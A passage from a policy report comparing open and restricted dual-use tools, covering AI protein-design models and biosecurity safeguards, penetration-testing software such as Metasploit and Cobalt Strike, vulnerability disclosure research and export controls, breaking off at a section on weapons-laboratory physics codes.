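Protein design is the reverse of structure prediction. A scientist who wants a protein that binds to a particular virus, for example, can use RFdiffusion, a free program from the University of Washington, to generate a suitable shape. A second program proposes amino acid chains that should fold into that shape, and a predictor such as AlphaFold predicts whether they would. The scientist then orders DNA that encodes the best candidates, gets cells to make the proteins, purifies them and tests them, and many fail.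 In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to design complete genomes for a virus that infects only bacteria, and 16 of roughly 300 designs worked.

Most of the work of developing a medicine also remains after researchers know a protein's correct shape. They still have to establish what the protein does in a disease, find a molecule that binds to it, test the molecule for toxicity in animals and then run clinical trials. Hill and Stein give the example of an HIV protein whose structure scientists first reported in 1989. US regulators approved the first drug against it in 1995, after the AIDS emergency had shortened a process that normally takes 10 to 15 years.

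### One open release and one delayed release

DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2's competition result in November 2020 and published the code in July 2021. DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory also put 365,000 predicted structures in a free database, which held more than 200 million a year later. Biologists could look up a protein's predicted structure there without installing anything. The licence at first limited the trained weights to non-commercial use, but DeepMind dropped that condition in January 2022.

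AlphaFold 3 can also predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including many drugs. *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 article in May 2024 without the model's code. Scientists could use the model only through a website, which limited them to non-commercial work and a set number of jobs a day. The website did not let them test how proteins would behave with potential drugs (Human Progress, *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*).

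Roland Dunbrack, who had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 article for *Nature*, said he had repeatedly asked for the code and not received it (Retraction Watch, *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024). More than 1,000 scientists signed a protest letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*. DeepMind soon promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and did so on 11 November 2024.

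DeepMind's stated reason for the restriction was commercial, as its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief appeared to suggest that biosecurity had also justified publishing without code, but ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion article in favour of openness, notes that DeepMind never explicitly gave that reason. The episode is therefore evidence of how long a restriction lasts, but not of whether one designed for security would work.

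### How many months the restriction bought

Other groups began building substitutes at once. The *Nature* article described the method in detail, so they knew what to build.

| Date | Release | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | AlphaFold 3 website | Anyone, for non-commercial work within its limits |
| September 2024 | Chai-1, from the US company Chai Discovery | Anyone through a free website, including companies; the downloadable weights were at first for non-commercial use |
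| November 2024 | AlphaFold 3 code, with weights on application | Researchers at non-commercial organisations |
| November 2024 | Boltz-1, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Anyone, including companies |
| Early 2025 | Protenix, from the Chinese company ByteDance | Anyone, including companies |
| October 2025 | Preview of OpenFold3, from a consortium of universities and companies | Anyone, including companies |

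For academics, the restriction lasted about four months if Chai-1 was good enough for their purpose, and six if they needed AlphaFold 3 itself. During those months they could still use the website for ordinary predictions, but they could not run thousands of predictions, study potential drugs or modify the program.

AlphaFold 3's terms still exclude drug companies. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reports that the terms limit both the weights and their output to non-commercial organisations. But companies could use Chai-1's website after four months and download a comparable program after about six, so Isomorphic Labs gained a lead of roughly half a year over competitors willing to use a substitute. The lead may have been somewhat longer, because companies needed time to test the new programs.

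DeepMind had faced a similar race with AlphaFold 2. It had presented its competition result but not yet published the method when a team at the University of Washington built RoseTTAFold, a free program that came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The two groups published on the same day in July 2021, less than eight months after the competition result. In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) estimate that training RoseTTAFold would cost about $10,000 in rented computing. They cite a reported cost of $63 million for training GPT-4, then the leading language model.

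Low training costs and published methods probably explain most of the speed of copying. The estimate of four to eight months therefore applies only to tools whose makers describe how they work. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced a more accurate drug-design system without publishing its code or method, so that system should be harder to copy. Nobody has measured what science lost while AlphaFold 3 was restricted, or established whether the delay stopped anyone with harmful aims.

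### What AlphaFold 2 changed in the laboratory

The studies of AlphaFold 2 measure its benefits better than most of the evidence on older software does. Hill and Stein had a natural comparison group in the proteins that already had an experimental structure when the predictions appeared. These made up 8 per cent of the about 570,000 important proteins in a curated database. AlphaFold added little for them, but gave scientists a first look at the structures of many of the others.

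Hill and Stein compared how the number of papers on each group changed between 2017 and 2024, excluding papers that only reported a structure. Research on the newly predicted proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to research on the others, and the gap reached 35 to 40 per cent by 2024. Papers on the newly predicted proteins were also about 50 per cent more likely to cite AlphaFold, which supports the view that AlphaFold caused the increase.

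These percentages describe a shift in attention, so they don't show that biology as a whole produced that much more research. Some scientists may have switched from familiar proteins to unfamiliar ones. The newly predicted proteins also started from a low base, as the others had 9 to 18 times as many papers each.

The new structures helped researchers study fertilisation, for example. The biochemist Andrea Pauli knew that a protein on zebrafish eggs called Bouncer was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. Her team used AlphaFold to identify a little-known sperm protein, Tmem81, as a likely part of the answer, and proposed that it joined two other proteins to bind Bouncer. They then tested this in the laboratory and published the result in 2024.

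AlphaFold 2 has not replaced experiments. Hill and Stein found that laboratories deposited new structures at almost the same rate as before, and often used its predictions to speed up the work. X-ray data lack part of the information needed to reconstruct a protein, but researchers can supply it by using a similar structure as a starting model. Just under half of the crystal structures of proteins with no known relative were solved this way before AlphaFold, and the share then rose by 21 percentage points.

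Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found a much larger effect on experiments. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49 per cent higher than the baseline for structural biology. If the tool had caused the whole difference, the total number of structures submitted should have risen noticeably as adoption spread. Much of the difference is probably because productive researchers adopted the tool sooner. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to match similar researchers but acknowledge that they could not rule this out. Innovation Growth Lab's *Impacts of AI in science* discloses that Google DeepMind supported their study, though Innovation Growth Lab says it kept full control of the analysis.

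Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold 2 led experimenters to study less familiar proteins. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that the share of new structures from unfamiliar protein families had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year but stopped falling after AlphaFold 2. By late 2024, the share was 4.4 points higher than if the earlier trend had continued.

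Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, instead compared proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicted well with those it predicted badly. Good predictions for the whole of a protein raised the number of its experimental structures by 41 per cent, but the gain came from proteins that scientists had already solved at least once. The number of proteins solved for the first time did not increase, and these proteins were more often close to known ones.

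The results differ partly because the studies use different baselines. A decline can stop without any increase in first structures, so they are partly compatible. But Sun and colleagues found the improvement mainly among proteins with confident predictions, where Mohnen and Gans found no increase in first structures. The studies also define novelty differently. Until someone applies both definitions to the same data, the safest conclusion is that AlphaFold 2 helped experimenters do more with known proteins, but its effect on exploration in the laboratory is uncertain. Hill and Stein's evidence that other biologists turned to less-studied proteins is stronger.

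### Citations, discoveries and medicines

Studies find smaller benefits when they measure outcomes closer to patients. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that papers building on AlphaFold 2 received 29 per cent more citations than the baseline, but the researchers published only 2.5 per cent more. Papers building on other leading methods in structural biology had about the same citation advantage. A paper may also cite AlphaFold only to mention it in the introduction.

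Papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were almost twice as likely as the baseline to be cited in a clinical article, a possible sign of progress towards treatments. Individual researchers and laboratories showed no such increase. The study counted 267 clinical publications among nearly 41,000 papers that directly cited AlphaFold 2's main articles. One of the researchers later called the effect on applied innovation "moderate and mixed" in Innovation Growth Lab's essay *AI and science are colliding*.

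Hill and Stein looked for an earlier sign of new medicines by counting published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein. They found no increase for the newly predicted proteins in the three years after release. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep much of this work secret, so the study could have missed a moderate increase. Hill and Stein's preferred explanation is that knowing a protein's shape is not enough to justify a drug project when scientists still know little about what it does.

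Google DeepMind's own figures are more impressive but harder to interpret. Its *Impact stories* credits the database with potentially saving hundreds of millions of years of research. That figure makes sense only if laboratories would otherwise have spent a year or more on each of 200 million proteins, but they had solved only 130,000 structures in half a century. The company also says that over 30 per cent of papers citing AlphaFold relate to disease. Using a standard medical index, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that the share was 9.4 per cent among papers that cited AlphaFold 2 directly, compared with about 24 per cent for structural biology generally.

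### Universities and countries

Free access may have helped less famous universities. In *AI-qualizing Science*, Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025) divided the world's top 500 universities into four groups that had each produced a quarter of the articles in 17 leading journals. The lowest-ranked group, with 364 universities, increased its share of structural biology articles from just over 24 per cent to nearly 29 per cent in the two years after the first AlphaFold appeared in 2018, and to 30 per cent by 2023.

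It is doubtful that AlphaFold caused most of this, because the largest gain came before DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, when few laboratories could have used its predictions. The result for other protein research is more consistent with an effect from AlphaFold. The lowest-ranked group's share of that research did not change after 2018 but rose from 26 to 30 per cent in two years after AlphaFold 2. Divakaruni and colleagues found no similar change in subjects unrelated to proteins, but they did not identify which universities used the program.

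DeepMind counts more than three million users of the database in over 190 countries, including over a million in low- and middle-income countries. But *Towards globally equitable bioinformatics adoption* reports that researchers in low- and middle-income countries are still underrepresented in developing and applying such tools, even free ones. They often lack computing resources, training and long-term funding. The COVID-19 sequencing programs had the same problem. AlphaFold's database reduces it only for scientists who need just a ready-made prediction.

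### Rating the risks of biological tools

In 2025, two policy research organisations, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. According to *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, the index considers a tool's capabilities relevant to misuse, its maturity and its availability. It covers 57 leading tools and places 13 in the highest-risk category. Eight of those 13 were fully open.

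The index relies on expert judgement to estimate potential for harm. It does not name the tools it assessed, presumably to avoid advertising them, so outsiders cannot check whether a rating is reasonable. RAND has since started a successor, the *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Its description lists predicting viral mutations as one capability that could be misused, which makes some specialised tools more worrying than a general structure predictor like AlphaFold 2.

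A survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found safeguards in only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools. Many of the others are probably harmless and need none, so the shortfall is smaller than this figure implies. But several of the most capable tools come from university groups with little money for security, and Moulange and colleagues warn that rules written for large AI companies could burden such groups heavily.

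No publicly known attack has involved a protein-design tool. This record is even less informative than the one for genome databases. Five years without an attack rule out only a yearly risk above about 45 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence), and the tools have improved during those years.

### Leaving viruses out

Some developers have tried to publish a tool while removing its most dangerous uses. Hill and Stein mention that DeepMind and its European partner left viral proteins out of the AlphaFold database for safety reasons. But the program was public, so anyone with enough computing power could make the missing predictions. By 2024 another research group had published about 350,000 predicted structures of viral proteins. These were useful to virologists, but they also meant that the exclusion no longer withheld much.

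In February 2025, the Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, released Evo 2, an open model that can predict the effects of mutations or generate new DNA sequences. Its developers trained it on DNA from all domains of life but excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells.

Excluding those viruses from the training data weakened Evo 2 on them, as intended, and further training on public viral genomes only partly reversed this. In one test on a virus left out of the further training, the retrained model did only slightly better than guessing. Data exclusion therefore seems to stop people who use the model as published, but not those with the skill and data to retrain it. It also makes the model less accurate for legitimate virologists, and nobody has measured by how much.

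### Screening DNA orders

Most users of a protein-design program have to buy DNA before they can make anything. Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with a database of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. This screening works whether the design came from an open or a closed model.

In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI-designed proteins could get past the screening. Existing software looked mainly for similarity to known sequences, but design programs can propose proteins with unfamiliar sequences and predicted shapes similar to those of known proteins. The team generated tens of thousands of variants of proteins of concern on a computer and tested them against four screening programs, some of which missed many of the variants.

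The researchers told suppliers and biosecurity officials before publishing, and worked with software makers for several months on a fix. The updated programs caught an average of about 97 per cent of the variants that seemed most likely to function. The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked. A specialist biosecurity organisation now controls access to the sensitive data and code from the study.

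The repair is the best evidence that a downstream control can adapt to open tools. Openly available design programs helped create the problem, but the team also used them to find it. The repair's success depended on skilled people looking for the gap before an attacker did, and on suppliers installing the update. Not every supplier screens its orders, and some laboratories can make short pieces of DNA on their own machines. Screening will protect less well if either practice becomes more common without rules to cover it.

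### How much the tools help people without training

Specialised biological tools were built for experts, and Moulange and colleagues expected the first misuse to come from well-resourced groups with technical skill. The Belfer Center at Harvard University now considers lower barriers for inexperienced people the most immediate risk, citing the combination of open biological tools with large language models, which can search the literature and help correct mistakes. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) likewise treats biological tools as components of increasingly automated workflows. Users no longer need to know how to choose and run the right program if an AI agent can do it for them.

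Two experiments published in early 2026 tested how much language models help novices, with very different results. In the first, novices answered difficult biology questions on a computer, some with language models and some with only the internet. Those with language models were about four times as accurate. They also did better than experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets for which the researchers had expert scores.

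In the second experiment, run in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site randomly gave 153 novices either language models or only the internet and asked them to carry out a series of standard tasks with harmless materials. Of those with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the core series, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. A later analysis put the likely improvement on a typical task at about 40 per cent, but the data were consistent with anything from a modest loss to more than a doubling.

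A lack of practical laboratory skill was therefore still a strong barrier in 2025, even when AI supplied most of the necessary knowledge. The trial used models more than a year old, and today's agents are considerably better at planning long tasks. It also measured help from language models in general, so its results don't isolate the effect of publishing a protein-design tool. An experiment that gave every participant a current AI agent, but only half of them the specialised tool, would come much closer to isolating that effect.

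### Open release or managed access

Hill and Stein's results are the best argument for openness because they connect AlphaFold 2 to new research on proteins that scientists had neglected, but they do not fully separate the effect of open code from that of the free database. A biologist who looked up one structure would have benefited just as much if DeepMind had kept the weights private. The argument for publishing weights rests more on scientists who changed the program, ran it at scale or used it to check new designs. The proposed complex of sperm proteins in Pauli's work is an example of such use, since the free database then contained only single proteins.

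Openness also guards against dependence on one company. In 2024 DeepMind could decide which molecules outside scientists were allowed to study, and it limited them partly to protect a business. Boltz-1 and the other substitutes removed that power within months. Scientists had a similar reason to worry about GISAID's control over virus genomes.

Supporters of managed access want developers to match the restriction to the risk of each tool. NTI proposes several levels of access and checks on whether users are legitimate. AlphaFold 3's later terms suggest that such checks can be quick. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told colleagues to expect approval for the weights in two or three days. This is a much lighter burden than the licences that delayed encryption exports. However, DeepMind was checking for non-commercial use, which is easier to establish than good intentions.

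The strongest evidence for managed access is that retraining can undo a safeguard in an open model like Evo 2, whereas a developer that hosts a model can refuse a request or close an account. But others quickly copied AlphaFold 3, which is the strongest evidence against managed access. A single developer's restriction achieves little if a university can publish an equivalent six months later, and eight of the 13 tools that worried RAND most were already open. To be effective, managed access would therefore have to cover all the leading developers of a risky tool, preferably before any of them published a complete method.

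Open release seems justified for general structure predictors, because their measured benefits are substantial and there is no comparable evidence of harm. The case for restriction is much stronger for the few tools that could help someone make a human virus more dangerous, because their legitimate users are fewer and easier to identify, and a mistake could do far more harm. Screening DNA orders is worthwhile under either policy, because it also guards against misuse of model copies that nobody can recall.

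## Security-testing tools that attackers also use

The worst harm from open biological tools is still hypothetical, but criminals and spies routinely use the programs that security specialists write to test computer networks. Security companies count the servers that run these programs, so their misuse is the best documented among the older tools, although the counts are harder to interpret than they seem.

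### Why defenders publish attack tools

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an intruder can use, and an exploit is a program that uses it. In a penetration test, a company hires specialists to break into its own network and tell it what to fix. The specialists need much the same programs that criminals use.

Security researchers could keep the exploits they write private, but many publish them. A software company can dismiss a written warning as theoretical more easily than a working exploit. Administrators can run the exploit on their own machines to check that a patch has worked. Makers of detection software can study it before criminals use something similar, and newcomers to the profession can learn from it.

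Opponents reply that publication gives attackers free tools they would otherwise have had to buy or write. Paul Litvak, then a researcher at the Israeli security company Intezer, set out both positions in *VB2020* (Litvak, 2020). He observed that very little evidence supported either, though the argument had gone on for years, and he tried to supply some.

### From SATAN to Metasploit

In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that checked a network for a short list of well-known weaknesses and explained how to fix them. It did not break into anything, but commentators predicted a wave of break-ins because anyone on the internet could use it to scan someone else's network.

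The available figures do not show the wave of attacks. The CERT Coordination Center, which collected reports of security incidents, received 2,340 in 1994, 2,412 in 1995 and 2,573 in 1996, while the internet grew much faster. But these figures would have missed many attacks, because victims had to notice an attack and then choose to report it (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006, *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*).

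Later tools automated more of the testing. Gordon Lyon published Nmap, with its source code, in the hacker magazine *Phrack* in 1997. Nmap shows which machines on a network respond and what services they offer, and administrators still use it to find computers they had forgotten about. In 2003 HD Moore started Metasploit, which collects exploits in a common format so that testers can try many of them without writing their own. Metasploit now belongs to the security company Rapid7, which gives away the basic version under an open-source licence and sells a version with more automation and support.

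SATAN helped users find possible security weaknesses, while Metasploit let them exploit such weaknesses. Users of the earlier tools needed their own skill to break in, which made skill a "complement" in the terms used for AI models. Metasploit supplied some of that skill.

### Cobalt Strike, a product for vetted buyers

Cobalt Strike, which dates from 2012, is a commercial program that imitates an intruder already inside a network, so that a company can test whether its staff would notice. Fortra, which bought the product in 2020, checks its customers and requires them to obey export controls and limits on use, according to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023). Even so, criminals stole older versions and altered them to run without a valid licence, and the source code also leaked.

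Despite the vetting, Cobalt Strike was more common on intruders' servers than its free competitor, Metasploit. In 2020 the security company Recorded Future found more than 10,000 command-and-control servers, the computers from which intruders direct the machines they have taken over. Of these, 1,441 ran Cobalt Strike and 1,122 ran Metasploit, according to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*. By 2025 Cobalt Strike accounted for more than half of the servers running any offensive security tool, and Metasploit for just over 10 per cent, according to Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026).

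Recorded Future believes that both legitimate testers and attackers use most of the tools it tracks, so some of these servers belonged to testers. The 2020 figure for Cobalt Strike covers only unaltered installations, so it excludes intruders who had disguised theirs. Server counts also don't measure how many victims each server controlled.

In 2021 criminals used a pirated copy of Cobalt Strike to attack Ireland's health service, took over more than 80 per cent of its IT system and forced an organisation of over 100,000 people offline, according to Microsoft. Microsoft also linked the types of ransomware associated with pirated copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Some of these attacks delayed test results and chemotherapy. The link is fairly loose, because attackers can get the same ransomware into a hospital without Cobalt Strike. The figures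 also don't show how many of the attackers would have succeeded with Metasploit or a tool of their own.

Vetting may still have helped. Pirates often worked with old versions, and Fortra kept changing new versions to block the pirates' earlier methods. Vetting also left Fortra with legal rights it could later enforce. But no one has measured how many would-be intruders failed to get a copy.

### Litvak's map of open tools

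According to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020), Litvak searched thousands of malware samples already attributed to particular groups for code from 80 open-source projects, and added 29 script-based tools from security companies' reports. ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gives a larger total of 129 tools.

Litvak found that attackers at every level, from petty criminals to government agencies, used published tools. The most popular were remote-access programs and code libraries that help malware run unnoticed. Published password-stealing tools were less popular, and he thought this was because criminals could get better ones on underground forums. Attackers also rarely adopted tools that took real understanding to use, even clearly powerful ones.

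The map shows which groups used a tool at least once, not what share of attacks involved it. It probably overstates the importance of open tools, because researchers can recognise published code in malware much more easily than code a gang wrote for itself. The samples also came from groups that someone had caught and identified. Litvak did not try to estimate what the attackers would have done without the tools, and he told The Daily Swig that hard data on the benefits were still missing.

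### How attackers respond to disclosure

Studies of vulnerabilities come closer to measuring the effect of publication, because a flaw becomes public on a known date. Arora and colleagues used honeypots, computers set up only to attract intruders. They have no legitimate users, so any attempt to get in counts as an attack, even one a victim would not have noticed.

Arora and colleagues analysed traffic to 14 honeypots over nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003, looking for attempts to exploit 328 randomly chosen vulnerabilities. Attackers tried only 44 of them. By comparing how attacks changed over time, the researchers estimated that publishing a secret vulnerability without a patch added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. Patching a vulnerability that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48 per computer per day. Announcing a vulnerability and its patch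 together added 0.25, an increase that could be due to chance.

Patches also seem to help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. The first attack came an average of 16 days after a vulnerability was published with a patch, compared with 40 days when it was published without one.

These estimates are fragile. In another analysis of the same data, patching a public flaw increased attacks by 0.17 a day. In a third, which accounted for the time since publication and patching, it reduced them by about 31 a day, although the average flaw attracted fewer than one attack a day. Only 44 flaws were attacked, so a few heavily attacked ones could have changed the results considerably. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation. The study supports the view that publishing a flaw without a patch attracts attackers, but it does not support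 a precise estimate of how many.

In *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra used security alerts from 960 client firms of an American security provider to compare two ways of announcing a software flaw. The finder can tell everyone at once (full disclosure) or first tell the software maker or security companies privately (limited disclosure). They found that full disclosure brought attacks sooner and spread them to slightly more targets, but slightly reduced their total number.

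Their later paper, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), drew on 2.4 billion alerts and confirmed that full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more firms. The total number of attacks was about the same under both methods, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. In LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra infer that firms installed their defences faster and attackers moved on to other flaws.

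That explanation is plausible, but the alerts record attempted attacks, and an attempt in the first week is more likely to succeed than one made after most firms have patched. The same number of attempts could therefore mean more break-ins under full disclosure. The finders also chose how to disclose each flaw, so the two groups of flaws may have differed in other ways. And firms that pay for monitoring are probably better defended than most.

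Early disclosure of a flaw also led software makers to release patches sooner, according to a 2005 study that Arora and colleagues cite and two of them co-wrote. Much of the benefit of publishing flaws may come from this pressure on makers, which neither the honeypots nor the alerts could measure directly.

### When a delay helps

In a formal analysis from 2004, Arora, Telang and Xu concluded that a deadline works better than either permanent secrecy or instant publication. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software maker privately and promises to publish on a fixed date, whether or not the patch is ready. Instant publication exposes users before they can protect themselves. Under permanent secrecy, the maker has little reason to hurry, since its customers suffer most of the damage.

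A formula from the 2006 paper helps to show what the delay should depend on. If attackers choose their targets at random, then

expected successful attacks = k × n × (1 − θ)

where k is the number of attacks, n is the share of computers with the flaw, and θ is the share of owners who have protected themselves. Publication tends to raise k, because more attackers know about the flaw, but it also raises θ.

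Suppose a flaw affects one computer in five, and attackers who know about it try 1,000 computers a day. A patch will reach users on day 60. If the finder publishes the flaw on day 0, attacks start at once, but half the owners protect themselves by switching off the faulty feature. That gives 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 100 successful attacks a day, or 6,000 by day 60. If the finder waits until day 60 and no attacker discovers the flaw in the meantime, there are no successful attacks before the patch arrives.

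But suppose attackers discover the flaw themselves on day 10. The owners don't know about it and take no precautions, so θ is zero and 200 attacks succeed each day. That makes 10,000 successful attacks over the remaining 50 days, far more than under immediate publication. The two policies do equally well if attackers find the flaw on day 30, so waiting helps in this example only if they take longer. Once most owners have installed the patch, further secrecy protects few people and gives the remaining owners no reason to hurry.

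In practice nobody can patch millions of computers in secret, and the 16-day figure suggests that attackers study patches. Because of this, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days to produce a patch. If the maker meets that deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details.

People who disagree about whether to disclose a security flaw often disagree about how soon attackers would find it themselves. If attackers seldom rediscover flaws, disclosure mostly creates attacks that would not have happened, but if they often do, secrecy mostly keeps the victims ignorant. Eric Rescorla argued in 2004 that disclosure does more harm than good, because the steady discovery of flaws had not made software much better.

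Delaying release works better for a single flaw than for a toolkit. A patch can make one exploit useless, but no patch can do that to Cobalt Strike, because intruders can use it whatever weakness let them in. A delay gives defenders time to learn to detect such a tool, but that work has no definite end.

### The attempt to control intrusion software

Governments tried to restrict some of these tools through the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about forty countries agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods for export control. Each country decides how to apply the lists. In 2013 the members added "intrusion software", mainly because of evidence that repressive governments were using surveillance programs from abroad. Human rights groups had pressed for the change.

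The definition covered software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, if it also extracted or changed data or made a program run instructions from an outside source. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) shows how much ordinary security work that could include. For instance, some tools for examining a computer after a crime extract data from it, and many exploits written to prove that a flaw exists make a program run outside instructions. The members exempted debuggers and a few other kinds of program, but the definition's boundary remained unclear.

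In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed rules that explicitly covered penetration-testing products and technology for developing intrusion software, including unpublished commercial research on vulnerabilities. Google called the proposal dangerously broad and vague, and objected to the licensing costs for companies that invite outsiders to look for flaws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had fought the encryption controls, warned about the rules' effect on research. By July several security companies had formed a coalition against the rules, and the department withdrew them that month.

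American negotiators then tried to remove intrusion software from the international list. They failed, but by 2018 the list exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response. The European Union had meanwhile adopted the controls. The United States' own version took effect only in March 2022, with a broad exception for ordinary security work.

The Wassenaar controls excluded public-domain software from the start, and Ruohonen and Kimppa read this as effectively exempting open-source programs. The controls could therefore apply to a commercial product with vetted customers but not to Metasploit, which anyone can download. This distinction makes some sense if the aim is to stop companies from selling surveillance systems and support to repressive governments, but little sense if it is to keep attack tools from criminals, who used free or pirated copies anyway. Ruohonen and Kimppa also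 stress how little anyone knows about the market for offensive tools, so it is hard to say whether the controls have reduced even the sales they targeted.

### The campaign against pirated copies

In March 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group of healthcare organisations that share security information, obtained an order from a federal court in New York against servers running pirated copies of Cobalt Strike. They relied partly on copyright, because the pirates had copied and altered both companies' code. The order let them ask internet providers to disconnect the servers. In 2024 police in several countries took part in a similar operation called Morpheus. They reported 690 internet addresses to service providers, who took down 593 of them.

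In March 2025 Fortra's *Update stopping cybercriminals from abusing Cobalt Strike* said that unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80 per cent in two years, and that an illicit server now stayed online for less than two weeks on average after detection. Fortra sells the product and did not explain how it had counted the copies. Recorded Future's counts suggest a slower decline, with only slightly fewer Cobalt Strike servers in 2025 than in 2024, though it warns that its methods change from year to year.

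The numbers later fell steeply. Spamhaus, a non-profit that tracks spam and malware, counts newly found servers that criminals use to control other people's machines. The table gives its figures from *Botnet Threat Update* (2026).

| Servers running | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Strike | 3,451 | 1,110 | −68% |
| Sliver (open source) | 1,904 | 3,008 | +58% |
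| Havoc (open source) | 515 | 357 | −31% |
| Any malicious software | 21,425 | 14,952 | −30% |

Sliver is a free penetration-testing program that can do much of what Cobalt Strike does. It gained 1,104 servers, a little under half of the 2,341 that Cobalt Strike lost. But malicious servers of all kinds became rarer, so some of Cobalt Strike's loss probably had nothing to do with the campaign. If both programs had followed the general trend, Cobalt Strike would have had about 1,300 more servers than it did and Sliver about 1,700 fewer. Measured against that trend, Sliver's gain fully made up for Cobalt Strike's loss.

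These figures look as if gangs switched from one program to the other, but they don't prove it, because nobody has traced individual gangs making the switch. Spamhaus leaves open whether enforcement or a change of tactics caused the shift. The number of Cobalt Strike servers is a poor measure of the campaign's benefit. The number of successful intrusions with any tool would be a better one, but no one has published it.

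Enforcement probably still made extra work for criminals. A gang that loses its server has to set up another, and a gang that changes tools has to learn the new ones. Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) found that police actions against malicious servers often had only a temporary effect, which suggests that criminals can usually manage the extra work.

Sliver's makers could hardly use Fortra's legal approach, because their licence lets anyone copy and modify the program. Police can still act against criminals who use it, but having a copy does not infringe copyright. Withdrawing an open tool does not work well either. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that the security company ThreatBook discontinued CyberStrikeAI, its open AI tool for penetration testing, in November 2026 after attackers had abused it, but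 that independent copies stayed online.

### Which attackers and defenders gained

Government hackers can usually write their own tools, so publication adds little to their abilities, but it does help them hide who they are. Turla, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence, used Metasploit for about two years as its first step into a network. A victim who caught the intrusion at that stage would find only a program that anyone could have been using. Microsoft has also seen groups working for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran use pirated Cobalt Strike. Restricting these tools would have removed some of this cover but would hardly have stopped the spying.

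Organised criminals probably gained more. Litvak describes a middle group, mostly criminals, who understand the published tools well enough to adapt them and would otherwise have to spend scarce money on writing their own. Less skilled attackers paste in code they barely understand, and often leave in text that gives them away. Complicated tools are of little use to this second group, but a package with everything needed for an intrusion can help them. Litvak doubts that publishing such packages does much good. His evidence supports treating these packages differently from a short program that demonstrates one flaw, though he did not compare the benefits of the two.

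Defenders with skilled security teams gained most, because they can run a new tool against their own networks and set up their systems to recognise it. HITB's *Offensive Security Tooling is Great, Here is a Defender Telling You Why*, a conference talk, makes this argument about what it calls the more mature detection community. In June 2020, for example, Intezer searched for malware containing a popular open-source library and found many samples from Lazarus, a North Korean group, that other security products had almost entirely missed. The search worked only because Lazarus had used the library instead of writing its own code for that part.

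An organisation that patches late gets few of these benefits and faces the same attackers. Ransbotham and Mitra warn that disclosure may harm weaker and poorer parts of society more, and that it does more harm when defenders are already overloaded. A small hospital with two IT staff doesn't run penetration tests, and it may take months to install a patch that a bank installs in days. Automatic updates would probably help the hospital more than any rule about who may download Metasploit, because they shorten the period in which a published exploit still works.

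## Physics codes from weapons laboratories: some released, some restricted

Weapons laboratories could control their programs, which physicists call codes, more tightly than the makers of Metasploit or Cobalt Strike could, because one government paid for the work and employed the programmers. US laboratories gave some codes away, licensed others and kept many to themselves, so their history includes useful software that stayed restricted. Comparing the released codes with the restricted ones is not a controlled test, because the codes do different jobs and officials presumably released the ones that worried them least.

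| Code | What it models | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| DYNA3D, until 1988 | Structures in a collision | Anyone |
| Livermore's later versions of DYNA3D | The same | The laboratory and authorised collaborators |
| LS-DYNA, its commercial successor | The same, and much else | Paying customers |
| MCNP | Radiation passing through matter | Licensed users, with a government review for people from many countries |
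| Geant4 and OpenMC | Radiation passing through matter | Anyone |
| Most hydrocodes | Materials under extreme shock, as in an explosion | The US Department of Energy and its laboratories |

### What the codes calculate

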